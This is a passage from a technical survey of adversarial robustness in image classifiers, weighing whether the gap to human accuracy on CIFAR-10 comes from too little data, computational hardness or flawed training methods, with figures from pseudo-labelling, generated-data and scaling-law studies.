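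Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) proved in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* that this works even when the rough classifier's pseudo-labels are right only about 58% of the time. A wrong pseudo-label adds θ to the average with the wrong sign. This shortens the average but leaves its direction largely unchanged, and the classifier's answers depend only on the direction. The noise shrinks as unlabelled points are added. The learner needs only as many labels as ordinary learning does, and its total number of examples is within a constant factor of what it would need if every example were labelled.

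In *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (2019), Uesato, Alayrac and colleagues proved a similar result with one labelled example and on the order of ε²√d unlabelled ones. Zhai and colleagues instead used the direction in which the unlabelled points vary most, which runs roughly through both centres. A single labelled point then shows which end belongs to which class. Their proof uses more unlabelled points, on the order of d.

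The task still requires √d examples in total, but a shortage of them would be cheaper to fix, because collecting unlabelled pictures costs much less than paying people to label them.

### Removing the labels from real data

To test the theory on pictures, two of the groups took existing training sets and hid most of the labels. They trained an ordinary network on the labelled part, used it to label the rest, and then trained adversarially on all the pictures. The best method of Uesato and colleagues also penalised changes in the network's current answers. For comparison, both groups also trained with the true labels of the extra pictures.

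| Test | Labelled pictures | Extra pictures | Robust accuracy, labelled pictures only | With extra pictures, labels hidden | With extra pictures and their true labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uesato and colleagues, CIFAR-10, budget 8/255 | 4,000 | 32,000 | 32.5% | 54.1% | 55.5% |
| Uesato and colleagues, SVHN, budget 0.01 | 1,000 | 60,000 | 66.0% | 84.4% | 86.2% |
| Carmon and colleagues, SVHN, budget 4/255 | 73,000 | 531,000 | 75.3% | 86.0% | 86.4% |

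In all three tests, the extra pictures raised robust accuracy by 10 to 22 points, and the true labels added less than two points more. Uesato and colleagues also varied the quality of the pseudo-labels on CIFAR-10. Even when the labelling network mislabelled about 48% of the pictures, the final network was 6.3 points more robust than the best one trained on labelled pictures alone. This agrees with the Gaussian theory, in which poor pseudo-labels still help.

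### Extra pictures from the web

Hiding labels shows how much worse a network does with a smaller training set, but it can't produce a better network than the full set does. For that, both groups needed new pictures that resembled CIFAR-10. They took them from 80 Million Tiny Images, whose makers had searched the web for 75,062 words and collected the results without human checking. CIFAR-10 was made by sorting and labelling a small part of the same collection by hand.

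Most of the other pictures show something outside the ten classes. Carmon and colleagues therefore trained a network to recognise the ten classes and an eleventh category for everything else. They kept the 50,000 highest-scoring pictures for each class, half a million in all, and excluded any close to a CIFAR-10 test picture. An ordinary network supplied the pseudo-labels. For the final training they used TRADES, a variant of adversarial training that penalises the network when an attack changes its answer.

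With the extra pictures, robust accuracy at 8/255 was 62.5% under the strongest attack tested, compared with 55.4% for the best earlier network, which was trained with TRADES on CIFAR-10 alone. Accuracy on unaltered pictures also rose, from 84.9% to 89.7%. Ordinary training on the same extra pictures gave 96.4% on unaltered pictures and 0% under attack, so the extra data gave no robustness without attacks during training.

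Carmon and colleagues also trained networks whose accuracy they could guarantee against every change within a smaller budget of 2/255. The extra pictures raised this certified accuracy from 58.6% to 63.8%. Two popular methods of making altered copies of the labelled pictures raise ordinary accuracy, but they gave essentially no gain in robustness. The first 100,000 extra pictures produced about half the gain of all 500,000.

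Robust accuracy rose by seven points when the training set became eleven times as large, whereas in the Gaussian example ten times as many examples raised it from 2% to 99.8%. The extra pictures were less carefully chosen than the originals, which probably reduced the gain, but the Gaussian model is clearly a poor guide to how quickly more data helps on photographs.

Uesato and colleagues found smaller gains, which depended on the attack. They added 200,000 pictures from the same source and trained a network as deep as the earlier TRADES one. Robust accuracy rose from 57.11% to 62.18% under a common twenty-step attack, but only from 52.58% to 53.35% under a stronger one. Raising the number of extra pictures to 500,000 lowered robust accuracy to 48.99%. They attributed the drop to pictures that did not belong to any of the ten classes.

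They also noticed that on the enlarged training sets their networks had low robust accuracy even on the training pictures, because the networks were now too small for the data. When they tripled the depth and kept the 200,000 extra pictures, robust accuracy under the stronger attack reached 56.30%. Most of their 3.7-point improvement appeared only after they enlarged the network along with the data, and later work with generated pictures has also enlarged both.

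## What would each explanation predict?

Networks became more robust when Carmon's and Uesato's groups trained them on extra pictures from the web. These gains are consistent with both the data explanation and a computational obstacle, because on some hard tasks extra examples can reduce the computing time needed. To tell the explanations apart, we have to work out what each one predicts when researchers add data, computing time or parameters.

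### When extra data replaces computation

Many statistical problems have two thresholds. Above the lower one, a learner with unlimited time can find the answer from the data. Known efficient algorithms succeed only above the higher one. Theorists call the range between the thresholds a computational-statistical gap. In *High-Dimensional Statistics*, Maleki, Sen and colleagues (2026) label the regions below, within and above this gap "impossible", "hard" and "easy".

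*Computational Complexity of Statistics* (Wein, 2025) opens with the planted clique problem. Suppose a coin toss decides whether each pair among a million people know each other, and then k people chosen at random are all introduced to one another. The task is to find these k people from the list of who knows whom. By chance alone, the largest group in which everyone knows everyone has about 40 members. A search through all groups of the right size would find a hidden group somewhat larger than that, but it would be impractical because there are about 10¹⁹² groups of even 40 people. The best known fast algorithms need a hidden group whose size is proportional to the square root of the number of people, which is 1,000 here, and decades of effort have not produced better ones.

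In learning, the number of examples corresponds to the size of the hidden group. The satisfiability task of Blanc and colleagues has a gap of this kind, but they designed the task to have one. Daniely, Linial and Shalev-Shwartz (2013), in *More data speeds up training time in learning halfspaces over sparse vectors*, found a gap in a more natural problem. The learner looks for the best rule that compares a weighted sum of the n input coordinates with a threshold, when only three coordinates of each input are non-zero. A number of examples proportional to n is enough in principle. Under a widely believed assumption about random logical formulas, no efficient learner can succeed with that few, and extra examples speed up training.

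Robust learning from photographs could have a similar gap, so a gain from extra data doesn't refute the hardness explanation. Such a gain is evidence only against the stronger claim that efficient learning is impossible with any number of examples, which Blanc and colleagues distinguish from a gap. Maleki and colleagues regard the general question of whether extra examples can make up for limited computing as largely open. They also list how such gaps appear in deep learning as an open question.

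### Polynomial and exponential costs

How much a feasible increase in resources helps depends on how fast the required resources grow as the task gets harder, and one artificial task can show both extremes. *Pareto Frontiers in Neural Feature Learning* (Edelman, Goel and colleagues, 2023) describes a light bulb controlled by k out of n switches. Flipping any one of these k switches the bulb between on and off, and the others do nothing. The learner sees random settings of all n switches, along with whether the bulb is on, and has to identify the k that matter.

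With 100 switches, six of which matter, there are about 1.2 billion possible sets of six. Each example rules out about half of the remaining sets, so a little over 30 examples are enough in principle. Gradient descent needs far more resources, because the examples look like random noise until it has found the right set. Edelman and colleagues prove a limit for gradient descent with slightly noisy gradients. For some set of switches, it will fail at least half of the time unless the number of examples times the number of parameters times the number of training steps exceeds roughly a quarter of the number of possible sets, which is about 300 million here.

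A network with 1,000 parameters and 1,000 examples therefore needs at least about 300 steps, and doubling the examples lowers this minimum to about 150. In the researchers' experiments with small two-layer networks, wider networks could likewise succeed with fewer examples. The neurons in these networks start with random connections, so a wider network is more likely to include a few neurons that start close to the right switches.

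Now suppose that 50 of the 100 switches matter. The number of possible sets rises to about 10²⁹. A billion parameters, a billion examples and a million steps multiply to 10²⁴, about 100,000 times smaller than the number of sets, so doubling any of them would make no visible difference. If k stays fixed as n grows, the resources needed grow polynomially, like nᵏ, and adding more brings success steadily closer. But if k grows in proportion to n, the resources needed grow exponentially, and feasible increases soon achieve nothing.

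An algorithm that needs only polynomial resources can also be impractical. Theorists count sum-of-squares optimisation, a powerful method, as efficient, but Maleki and colleagues quote an estimate that it would need something like a petabyte of memory for 100 variables at a moderate accuracy setting.

### The predictions side by side

The table lists what each explanation predicts about the errors that remain on CIFAR-10 at the standard perturbation budget, where the best network reaches 74% robust accuracy and people reach about 90%. The hardness explanation has two rows because its predictions depend on how fast the required computation grows.

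| Explanation | More real data | More computing on the same data | Larger networks | Unlimited data | A better algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardness, exponential cost | no gain | no gain | no gain | no gain | none exists |
| Hardness, polynomial cost | steady but expensive gains | gains, if the pictures already determine the answer | gains | the shortfall closes | cheaper gains, up to a limit |
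| Data | steady gains | no gain | no gain once the network is large enough | the shortfall closes | little gain |
| Method | small gains, then a plateau | small gains, then a plateau | gains only if size is the fault | a plateau below human accuracy | a large gain |

If robust learning takes exponential computation, even an unlimited supply of real pictures won't help, because an efficient learner can extract almost none of the robust signal from any number it could process. More computing on the same pictures won't help either, because the search would take more computation than anyone could provide. A larger network can try more possibilities at once, but even a million times as many is a negligible share of an exponential number. Someone might find a faster algorithm, but it would still take exponential time.

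If the computation needed is polynomial, the predictions are different. More pictures help by making the search easier, though each further gain takes a larger increase. More computing also helps if the pictures contain enough information, because a slower search can get more out of them. Larger networks help in the same way as wider ones did with the light bulb. They may help even more if the robust classifier takes a lot of computing to run, because a larger network does more computing for each picture. With unlimited pictures, the shortfall should disappear. Wein notes that problems with a fixed distribution and ever more samples tend to have no gap, and photographs of a fixed size roughly fit that description.

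A better algorithm could reduce the number of samples needed, but only down to the higher of the two thresholds, and nobody knows exactly where that is. Proofs in the statistical query model can overestimate it. Maleki and colleagues give the example of finding a hidden pattern in noisy four-dimensional arrays with p entries along each side. Statistical query learners need at least about p³ samples, but an efficient method outside the model needs about p². With p = 100, that is a million samples compared with 10,000.

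The data explanation predicts steady gains from more pictures until there are enough to reach human accuracy. Once training has found the best classifier the pictures allow, more computing on them won't help, because they don't contain the information needed for a better one. The network has to be large enough to represent that classifier, and may have to grow with the training set, but neither a larger network nor a better algorithm can supply the missing information. In the Gaussian task of Schmidt and colleagues, the same minimum number of examples applies to every learner. An algorithm with built-in knowledge of photographs might need fewer pictures, but that knowledge would be replacing data.

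Under the method explanation, more pictures and computing bring a network closer to the best its faulty method can achieve, but even unlimited pictures can't take it further. Linear classifiers reach such a plateau in the Bernoulli task. Larger networks help if the old ones were too small to represent a robust classifier, and otherwise reach the same plateau. This explanation differs most from the others in the last column, where it predicts that a better algorithm would do much better with the same 50,000 pictures and a feasible amount of computing.

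The data explanation and polynomial hardness make the same predictions for more real data and for unlimited data, so experiments that only enlarge the training set can't distinguish between them.

### Robust overfitting

Adversarially trained networks can be far more robust on their training images than on new ones, and people often take this gap as evidence of too little training data. Schmidt and colleagues drew that conclusion from their CIFAR-10 network.

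Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, followed this difference through training. They trained a network on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 and attacked the test pictures with ten steps of projected gradient descent. Robust accuracy on the test pictures peaked at 56.8%, shortly after the hundredth pass through the data, and fell to 48.6% by the end of training, while accuracy on the attacked training pictures kept rising. On ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, robust accuracy at 4/255 fell from 37.3% to 14.5%. They called this decline robust overfitting. In ordinary training, by contrast, accuracy on new pictures usually keeps improving or stays level.

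The method is clearly responsible for the decline itself, because stopping early recovers the eight lost points on CIFAR-10 without new pictures. With early stopping, the basic method of Mądry's group matched virtually all the newer methods that Rice and colleagues compared it with. Its accuracy was 57.7% under the attack used to evaluate TRADES, compared with the 56.6% originally reported for TRADES. But early stopping doesn't explain why a network that can withstand attacks on its training pictures fails on so many new ones.

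A shortage of data would explain why a network is robust on its training pictures but not on new ones, since many classifiers fit a small training set and most of them do badly on new pictures. But the same gap can appear on a computationally hard task with plenty of data. In the pseudorandom-function task of Degwekar and colleagues, with 128-bit inputs, a program could correct the flipped bits in each string and look up the result in a stored list of training examples. On new strings, it could only guess once the attacker had overwritten the label bit. Its robust accuracy would be 100% on the training set and 50% on new strings, even though the training strings contain enough information to identify the secret key.

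Real networks can memorise in this way. Dong, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training*, replaced the CIFAR-10 labels with random ones, so no classifier could do better than 10% on new pictures. A network trained with TRADES still reached nearly 100% robust accuracy on the training pictures. The basic method failed to fit the random labels, although it reaches nearly 100% on the true ones. Dong and colleagues traced the failure to unstable gradients. Training succeeded when they began with unaltered pictures and gradually shifted the weight to attacked ones. High robust accuracy on training pictures therefore doesn't show that a task is learnable, and low accuracy may be due to the training procedure.

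Lee and Chung (2026), in *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation*, trained 60 networks of each of four designs, using six training methods. They took each network at its most robust point, before overfitting set in, and counted the CIFAR-10 training pictures that all 60 networks of a design got wrong. The count was 8,979 for the smallest design and 1,559 for the largest. In their theory, a network that cannot represent the robust pattern in a picture memorises irrelevant noise instead, and this noise eventually drowns out what the network had learned.

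Lee and Chung conclude that a network's size limits which pictures it can learn. That fits the method explanation, but polynomial hardness also predicts that larger networks will learn more pictures. Some of the improvement may also be memorisation, even before overfitting set in, because these were training pictures.

The results of the remedies that Rice and colleagues tried are just as ambiguous. Doubling the width of the network raised its best robust accuracy from 56.8% to 58.2%. In a smaller network, training on 500,000 extra pictures from the web raised that figure from 53.3% to 59.8%. Polynomial hardness predicts both gains, but so does the explanation that the networks were too small and had too little data. The harm from longer training shows only that extra steps of gradient descent are a poor way to use computing time. It does not contradict polynomial hardness, which predicts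 gains from more computing on the same pictures.

### Evidence that would separate them

A useful experiment would vary data and computing separately and record which combinations reach a given robust accuracy. Under the data explanation, no amount of computing is enough below a certain number of images. Under polynomial hardness, extra computing can replace some of the images, as in the light bulb example, until the lower threshold is reached. Under exponential hardness, accuracy would stay flat however much computing researchers added. Published scaling curves for image classifiers cover some of these combinations.

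The shape of a curve can mislead, though. In some of the light-bulb experiments, accuracy on new examples jumped long after the network had fitted its training set, so a flat stretch may come before a breakthrough. Steady progress can also require exponentially growing resources. Suppose a data set has several groups of equal size, and the labels depend on two switches out of 100 in the first group, three in the second, four in the third and so on. Each group has 20 to 30 times as many possible sets of switches as the one before, at least at the start. Accuracy would rise by the same amount each time researchers multiplied their resources by that factor. The curve would look like reliable progress until the next step took more resources than they had.

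Another approach is to train networks on artificial tasks whose best classifier is known. The designer of such a task can calculate the best possible robust accuracy, and often the number of examples needed to reach it, whereas for photographs human performance gives only a rough estimate of that limit. If a network has enough examples and still falls short, the cause must be computational hardness or the method used. If an efficient algorithm for the task is known, the cause must be the method. However, these tasks may lack whatever makes photographs difficult.

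The clearest evidence would be an algorithm that is much more robust with the same training images. If one reached 85% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 using only the standard 50,000 training images and feasible computation, neither a shortage of data nor hardness could explain why the previous best was 11 points lower. If it needed an enormous amount of computation, the result would rule out a shortage of data, but hardness would remain a serious possibility.

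A failure to find such an algorithm is much weaker evidence, because it is consistent with all three explanations. Theorists faced the same problem with the planted clique, where years of failure could mean either that no fast algorithm exists or that nobody has found it. So they proved that whole families of algorithms fail. According to Wein, every method based on low-degree polynomials, such as counting triangles of mutual acquaintances, fails when the hidden group is much smaller than the square root of the number of people. Proving something similar for photographs would first require a mathematical description of how photographs are distributed.

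## What have more data and more compute done for image classifiers?

The best robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 rose from 44% in 2017 to 74% in 2024. Researchers achieved this by training larger networks on additional real and generated images, using more compute. They often made several of these changes at once, so it takes care to work out how much each contributed and which explanation the gains support.

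### From 44% to 74%

The table lists the main steps, with accuracy under AutoAttack. WideResNet is the usual network design for this benchmark. The two numbers after the name give its depth in layers and its width relative to a basic version.

| Year | What changed | Network | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | adversarial training on the 50,000 original pictures | WideResNet-34-10 | 44.04% |
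| 2019 | the TRADES loss, same pictures | WideResNet-34-10 | 53.08% |
| 2019 | 500,000 extra pictures from the web | WideResNet-28-10 | 59.53% |
| 2020 | extra pictures and a much larger network | WideResNet-70-16 | 65.87% |
| 2021 | 1 million generated pictures | WideResNet-70-16 | 63.58% |
| 2023 | 50 million generated pictures of better quality | WideResNet-70-16 | 70.69% |
| 2023 | a modified network design | modified WideResNet-70-16 | 71.07% |
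| 2024 | 300 million generated pictures and more computing | WideResNet-94-16 | 73.71% |

The scores up to 2020 come from RobustBench. *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness* (Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues, 2023) gives the 2021 score, which Sven Gowal's group had reported. Bartoldson and colleagues give the later scores, including 70.69% from Zekai Wang's group and their own 73.71%.

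The 2020 network has about 266 million parameters, seven times as many as the one Carmon's group trained on web pictures. RobustBench also lists a version of it trained without extra pictures, which reached 57.14%, so the extra pictures added 8.7 points. The other 13 points gained since 2017 came from better training and larger networks, using only the original 50,000 pictures.

Larger networks seem to have helped mainly when there were extra images to train on. In the 2020 ranking, a network with 36 million parameters reached 62.76% with extra images, 3.1 points below the large network. Without extra images, a WideResNet-34-20 reached 56.82%, 0.3 points below the large network. The comparison is rough because the 34-20 network was already fairly big.

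In April 2026 the network of Bartoldson and colleagues still held first place on RobustBench. MeanSparse, which adds an operation to a trained network, had appeared to raise that network's robust accuracy to 75.28%. A stronger attack, which replaces the added operation with a smoother one when computing gradients, lowered the figure to 73.10%, slightly below that of the original network. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) collected the 98 robust networks in this category of the ranking and found none published after 2024. Two years without a new record could mean that further gains now require a great deal of compute, or that fewer people are trying.

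Robust networks have also become more accurate on unaltered pictures, from 87.14% for the network of Mądry's group to 93.68% for the current leader. The leader gets about 26% of pictures wrong under attack, including the roughly 6% it already gets wrong unaltered. Ordinary networks are still more accurate on unaltered pictures. Bunzel puts the best at 99.5%, compared with an average of 93.65% for the ten most robust networks.

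On CIFAR-100, which divides the same number of pictures as CIFAR-10 into 100 classes, the best robust accuracy at 8/255 on RobustBench is 42.66%, even with 50 million generated pictures. Each class has a tenth as many training pictures, which could explain the lower score, but 100 classes are also harder to tell apart than ten.

### Training on generated pictures

Most of the progress since 2021 has come with generated data, meaning training pictures sampled from a generative model, usually a diffusion model. A diffusion model is a network that learns to remove noise from pictures. It makes a new picture by starting with pure noise and removing a little at a time.

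Better generators lead to more robust classifiers. Researchers measure a generator's quality by its Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares statistics of the generated pictures with those of real ones and is 0 when they match. Bartoldson and colleagues used one diffusion model at several settings, along with two other generators. The diffusion model had an FID of 35.54 with five denoising steps and 1.82 with twenty. The best of their generators reached 1.65.

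They also trained one network on 300 million generated pictures and no real photographs. Its robust accuracy was 71.7%, higher than that of any network published before 2024. The generators had therefore preserved most of what a classifier needs to resist attacks. In most of their other large runs, they used one real picture for every seven generated ones.

The gains depend on details of the training recipe that papers do not always make clear. Debenedetti and colleagues rebuilt the 2021 recipe with the same network design and million generated pictures, but got 59.92% instead of 63.58%. They checked their code and settings repeatedly and could not find the cause. This 3.7-point gap is larger than the gain from 70.69% in 2023 to 73.71% in 2024, so small differences between entries in the ranking are weak evidence of the value of any one ingredient.

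### What can a generated picture add?

Generated pictures raise a question for the data explanation. If a generator learns only from the 50,000 training pictures, its output depends on those pictures, random numbers and its designers' choices. The random numbers contain no information about horses or trucks, so a million generated horses cannot add any information about real horses that was not already in the training pictures or the generator's design. In information theory, this principle is called the data processing inequality.

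The Gaussian task of Schmidt and colleagues illustrates this for a case where data really are short. With the numbers used earlier, attacks succeed on about 98% of new points when the learner has seen a single example. Suppose the learner then generates a million points around its noisy estimate w of the class centre. The average of the generated points is almost exactly w, so the learner ends up with essentially the same classifier, and attacks still succeed on about 98% of new points.

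The results for photographs are different. The same network design reached 57.14% on the original pictures, 63.58% with a million generated ones and 70.69% with 50 million. Other parts of the training recipe also changed, so the generated pictures may not account for the whole gain. But if the generators were trained only on the original 50,000 pictures, those pictures were enough to reach 70.69% with suitable design choices. In that case, the 57.14% network fell short because it made poorer use of the same pictures, not because it lacked data.

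This argument is an inference from the published scores. Bartoldson and colleagues consider the benefit of larger generated training sets consistent with the large sample complexity that Schmidt's group described. But in Schmidt's theorem every example is a new observation of the world, which a generated image is not, so the benefit of generated images is not evidence for the kind of data shortage the theorem describes.

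The argument's first weakness is its assumption that the generators learned only from the standard training set. RobustBench marks the networks trained on 50 million or 300 million generated pictures as using no extra data, which is consistent with this assumption. In other cases, outside information clearly came in. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (Prach and Lampert, 2024) describes a network trained on a million generated pictures that its makers had filtered with a model trained on 940 million images. The filter can pass on knowledge about real pictures that the 50,000 original pictures do not contain, so this network's results can't show how much the originals were worth.

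Knowledge can also enter through the design of the generator. Engineers have spent years finding network designs that produce realistic pictures, and a design that works well on many kinds of photographs includes assumptions about what photographs look like. Even choosing the generator with the lowest FID adds a little outside knowledge, because FID is usually calculated with a network trained on ImageNet. In the Gaussian task, a learner who knew in advance that every number in θ was +1 or −1 would need fewer examples. The gains may therefore mean that good assumptions made up for missing data, rather than that the data were sufficient for any learner.

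The argument also doesn't cover pictures that still fool the best networks. A generator may reproduce a rare type of ship well after seeing 500 pictures of it, but not after seeing two. The 50,000 pictures may contain too little information to gain some of the remaining 26 points.

Even where the images contain enough information for robust classification, the argument does not explain why ordinary adversarial training made poor use of it. The method could be at fault, or extracting the robust signal could take a lot of computation, as the polynomial form of the hardness explanation predicts.

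### A formula for robust loss

To find out how far such gains can go, Bartoldson and colleagues fitted scaling laws, formulas that predict a network's performance from the resources used to train it. Their 238 training runs covered eight network sizes, from 6 million to 316 million parameters, and seven sets of generated pictures of different quality, with 5 million to 100 million pictures per run. Each network trained on each picture only once, apart from a few repeats. The runs took more than 10²² arithmetic operations in total.

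Their main formula predicts the loss on attacked test pictures:

L = A / N^α + B / D^β + E

Here N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training pictures, and the loss is the TRADES loss, which combines performance on unaltered and attacked pictures. The first term comes from the network's limited size and shrinks as the network grows. The second comes from the limited number of training pictures. E is the irreducible loss, which remains however large the network and training set become.

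For perfect generated pictures, with an FID of 0, the fitted values are A = 6.69, B = 9.89, E = 0.48, α = 0.24 and β = 0.23. Poorer pictures raise the irreducible loss and change the second term:

E′ = E × (1 + FID)^0.16

B′ = B / (1 + FID)^0.28

For the best real generator, with an FID of 1.65, E′ is about 0.56 and B′ about 7.5. The lower B′ means only that adding more images helps less when the images are poorer, so it is not an advantage.

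The researchers fitted the constants to some of the generators and tested the formula on others that they had left out, where it predicted the loss well. To convert the loss to accuracy, they fitted a straight line:

robust accuracy = 1.2575 − 0.7496 × L

The formula predicts accuracy under a forty-step attack, which is usually about one point higher than accuracy under AutoAttack. For the record network, with 366 million parameters and 500 million training pictures (300 million different ones, some used twice), it gives 73.6%. The network's measured accuracy under AutoAttack was 73.71%, slightly better than the formula predicts, perhaps because one training picture in eight was real.

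### What ten times more data buys

More pictures reduce the loss slowly because the exponent is 0.23. Using ten times as many pictures multiplies the second term by 10^−0.23, or 0.59, which removes 41% of the loss due to limited data. Halving that loss takes about 20 times as many pictures, and halving the loss due to limited network size takes a network about 18 times as large.

In terms of accuracy, take a network with 316 million parameters and the best generator. The formula gives:

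| Generated training pictures | Loss due to network size | Loss due to limited data | Irreducible loss | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 0.061 | 0.185 | 0.561 | 65.3% |
| 100 million | 0.061 | 0.109 | 0.561 | 71.0% |
| 1 billion | 0.061 | 0.064 | 0.561 | 74.3% |
| 10 billion | 0.061 | 0.038 | 0.561 | 76.3% |
| unlimited | 0.061 | 0 | 0.561 | 79.1% |

The first tenfold increase adds 5.7 points, the second 3.4 and the third 2.0. Only the first two rows are within the range the researchers measured systematically. The others are extrapolations.

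"More data" in this table also means more computing. Each picture is new to the network, so ten times as many pictures mean ten times as many training steps. Across the runs, the number of operations was close to 7,822 × N × D. We therefore cannot tell from the formula whether the benefit comes from the pictures or from the time spent training on them. If the generators learned only from the original 50,000 pictures, it is more natural to credit the benefit to more computing on the same data.

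Bartoldson and colleagues used the formula to find the best way to divide a fixed amount of computing between network size and number of pictures. When the pictures are good, both should grow at about the same rate. The 2023 record holder's network, with 267 million parameters, was too large for its computing budget. A network with 79 million parameters, trained on more pictures with the same total computing, reached 71.59%, about a point higher. If the formula is right, using ten times as much computing as the 73.71% network, divided this way, would add about 2.4 points.

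### The plateau near 90%

With unlimited parameters and unlimited perfect images, only the irreducible loss of 0.48 remains, which the conversion line maps to 89.8%. This is close to the human figure from the researchers' own small study, and they conclude that scaling can't fully solve the benchmark.

With the best existing generator, the plateau is about 84%, six points lower than with a perfect one. Since perfect generated pictures are equivalent to real ones, this gap is an estimate of what unlimited real pictures would add to unlimited generated ones. This suggests that, with current generators, the 50,000 original pictures could take a network from 57% to about 84% but no further. Gaining the last six points would require new photographs or a generator that learns more from the originals.

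The researchers estimate that reaching human accuracy would take about 10³⁰ operations, even with an unlimited supply of perfect pictures. That is about 700 million times the computation used for the record network, and it would take 25,000 of the fastest AI chips of 2024 3,000 years. By their formula for how best to divide computation between network size and training data, the network would have a few trillion parameters and train on tens of trillions of pictures. They argue that real progress needs more efficient training methods and better network designs.

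The plateau is much less certain than the slow gains below it. No network in the study came near 80%, so the estimate of irreducible loss depends on which of three formulas the researchers used. A second formula, which accounts for networks overfitting poor pictures, gives an irreducible loss of 0.52, or a plateau near 87%. The simplest fits a curve to the best loss at each level of compute and has no irreducible term, so it predicts no plateau.

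At 10²⁵ operations, about 7,000 times the compute behind the current record, the three formulas predict losses of 0.61, 0.63 and 0.50 for one of the better generators. The same conversion line gives accuracies of about 80%, 79% and 88%. The formulas agree in the range that has been measured, but these predictions beyond it differ by up to nine points. The match between the 90% plateau and the human figure is therefore interesting but weak evidence, especially since the human figure is a rough estimate.

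The fitted curves are also consistent with a cost that grows polynomially. Halving the loss above the plateau takes a network 18 times as large and 20 times as many pictures, or about 370 times as much computing. The cost therefore grows roughly like the power 8.5 of the required precision. A theorist would call this polynomial, although it is hopeless in practice. (The curves do not test the formal definition directly, because all the pictures were the same size.)

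### More computing on the same pictures

Debenedetti and colleagues had asked a similar question a year earlier with fewer images. They trained 320 networks on CIFAR-10 against maximum-norm attacks, varying the network size, the loss, the number of attack steps and the length of training. They trained some networks on only the original images and others on a million generated images as well. The training took more than ten thousand GPU hours.

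They took the best network at each level of computing and fitted a curve:

robust accuracy = 50.86 × (operations)^0.01

With this exponent, ten times more computing multiplies accuracy by 1.023, which would raise a network at 60% by 1.4 points. Raising 60% to 90% would take about 10¹⁷ times as much computing if the exponent were exactly 0.01. But the paper rounds the exponent to one digit, and an exponent of 0.015 would reduce the figure to about 10¹². The curve shows that gains were slow over the tested range of computing, which spans a factor of about a hundred, but it isn't useful for predicting how much computing human accuracy would require.

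The gain per tenfold increase is smaller than in the later study, which gained about 2.4 points even though its accuracy started higher. One likely reason is that Debenedetti's group used much of the extra computing for more attack steps and more passes over the same pictures, while Bartoldson's group gave the network new generated pictures at every step. Repeated passes also cause robust overfitting.

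Debenedetti and colleagues also trained a simple model to predict a network's robust accuracy from its settings. The most useful settings were whether the network was trained on generated pictures, which loss it used and how many parameters it had. The choice of loss and the averaging of parameters over time made a large difference without generated pictures, but when generated pictures were used, those choices mattered less and network size mattered more. This fits the 2020 ranking, where larger networks gained most when they had extra pictures.

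### More pictures with the same computing

Prach and Lampert's experiment comes closest to separating the effects of data and compute. They trained networks on random subsets of CIFAR-10, making proportionally more passes over smaller subsets so that every network received the same amount of training.

Their attacker is different and may move a picture by a Euclidean distance of 36/255, or about 0.14. Changing every colour value by 8/255 moves it by 1.74, about twelve times as far. Their accuracy is also certified, meaning that it counts only pictures for which a proof rules out any successful attack. Most of their networks are 1-Lipschitz, so moving the input by some distance moves the list of class scores by at most that distance. The top class's lead over any other can then shrink by at most √2 times the distance. If the lead is greater than √2 × 0.14, or about 0.2, no allowed attack can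 change the answer.

Each doubling of the training images raised certified accuracy by about 5 points, and a network trained on the full set reached about 62%. More compute on a fixed set helped much less, and the gains flattened out. The pattern was similar on MNIST and CIFAR-100. Across the three data sets, accuracy started near chance, rose by a steady amount with each doubling of the data, and leveled off as it approached 100%. Prach and Lampert conclude that the amount of training data is the main factor in robust performance.

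With long training, one of their networks reached almost perfect certified accuracy on the training pictures even for a distance of 1, seven times the usual budget, but it did much worse on new pictures. Network size therefore did not limit performance with 50,000 training pictures, although the researchers expect larger networks to help with much more data.

They also offer a possible reason for the steady gain per doubling. A new picture is easier to classify if the training set contains a similar one. For CIFAR-10, they estimated that the distance from a test picture to its nearest training picture shrinks like n^(−1/28), where n is the number of training pictures. Ten times as many pictures would bring the nearest one only 8% closer, and it would take at least 10³¹ pictures to have one within a distance of about 1 of a typical test picture. This applies to a classifier that only compares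 pictures, and a network can do better by learning which differences matter.

They also used a million generated pictures from Zekai Wang's group. The gains continued beyond 50,000 pictures, but for the 1-Lipschitz networks they shrank as the set grew. The researchers suggest that these networks were too small for so many pictures or that the pictures were not good enough. The best published 1-Lipschitz network, whose makers used the filter trained on 940 million images, reached 78.1%.

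### A task that needs exponentially many pictures

Prach and Lampert also support the data explanation with a theorem. Robust learning takes about √d times as many examples as ordinary learning in the Gaussian task, but it takes exponentially many in a task they construct.

For a training set of any size n, the designer chooses inputs with d coordinates, where d is about log₂ n + 7. The first d − 1 coordinates are each +1 or −1 at random, and the label is a completely random function of them. The last coordinate reveals the label but is so small that an attacker can erase it. For n = 50,000, d is 23. The 22 large coordinates have about 4.2 million combinations, and the training examples reveal the labels of at most 50,000 of them, or 1.2%. Once the attacker has erased the last coordinate, every learner has to guess the labels of the other combinations, so its robust accuracy is at most 50.6%.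 The complete table of labels would still be a robust classifier.

This is the toy version of the pseudorandom-function task, with a table too large to learn. Unlike in the cryptographic version, no short key generates the table, so the learner lacks the information it needs. The result is consistent with the earlier bound of Bubeck and colleagues, which grows with the logarithm of the number of candidate classifiers, because that number is 2 to the power 4.2 million here.

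To see whether CIFAR-10 shares this structure, the researchers split the pictures into 3,072 principal components, which are perpendicular directions ordered by how much the pictures vary along them. The first 512 account for 98% of the variation, and the other 2,560 account for 2%. An ordinary network given only those 2,560 components still classified 85% of test pictures correctly, while a 1-Lipschitz network got 9%, no better than guessing. These directions contain a useful signal that is too small to survive an attack, like the last coordinate in the theorem.

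The first 16 components are large enough to survive attacks and account for 72% of the variation, but even an ordinary network using only these reached just 43% accuracy on new pictures. With these 16 and the 2,560 small components, but without the middle ones, ordinary accuracy was 86% and certified accuracy 35%. Much of the signal that is both robust and learnable is therefore in the middle components. This matches the theorem only in part, because in the theorem nothing useful remains after the attack, whereas certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 reaches 62% and grows with every doubling of the data.

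### Ordinary networks and unlimited changes

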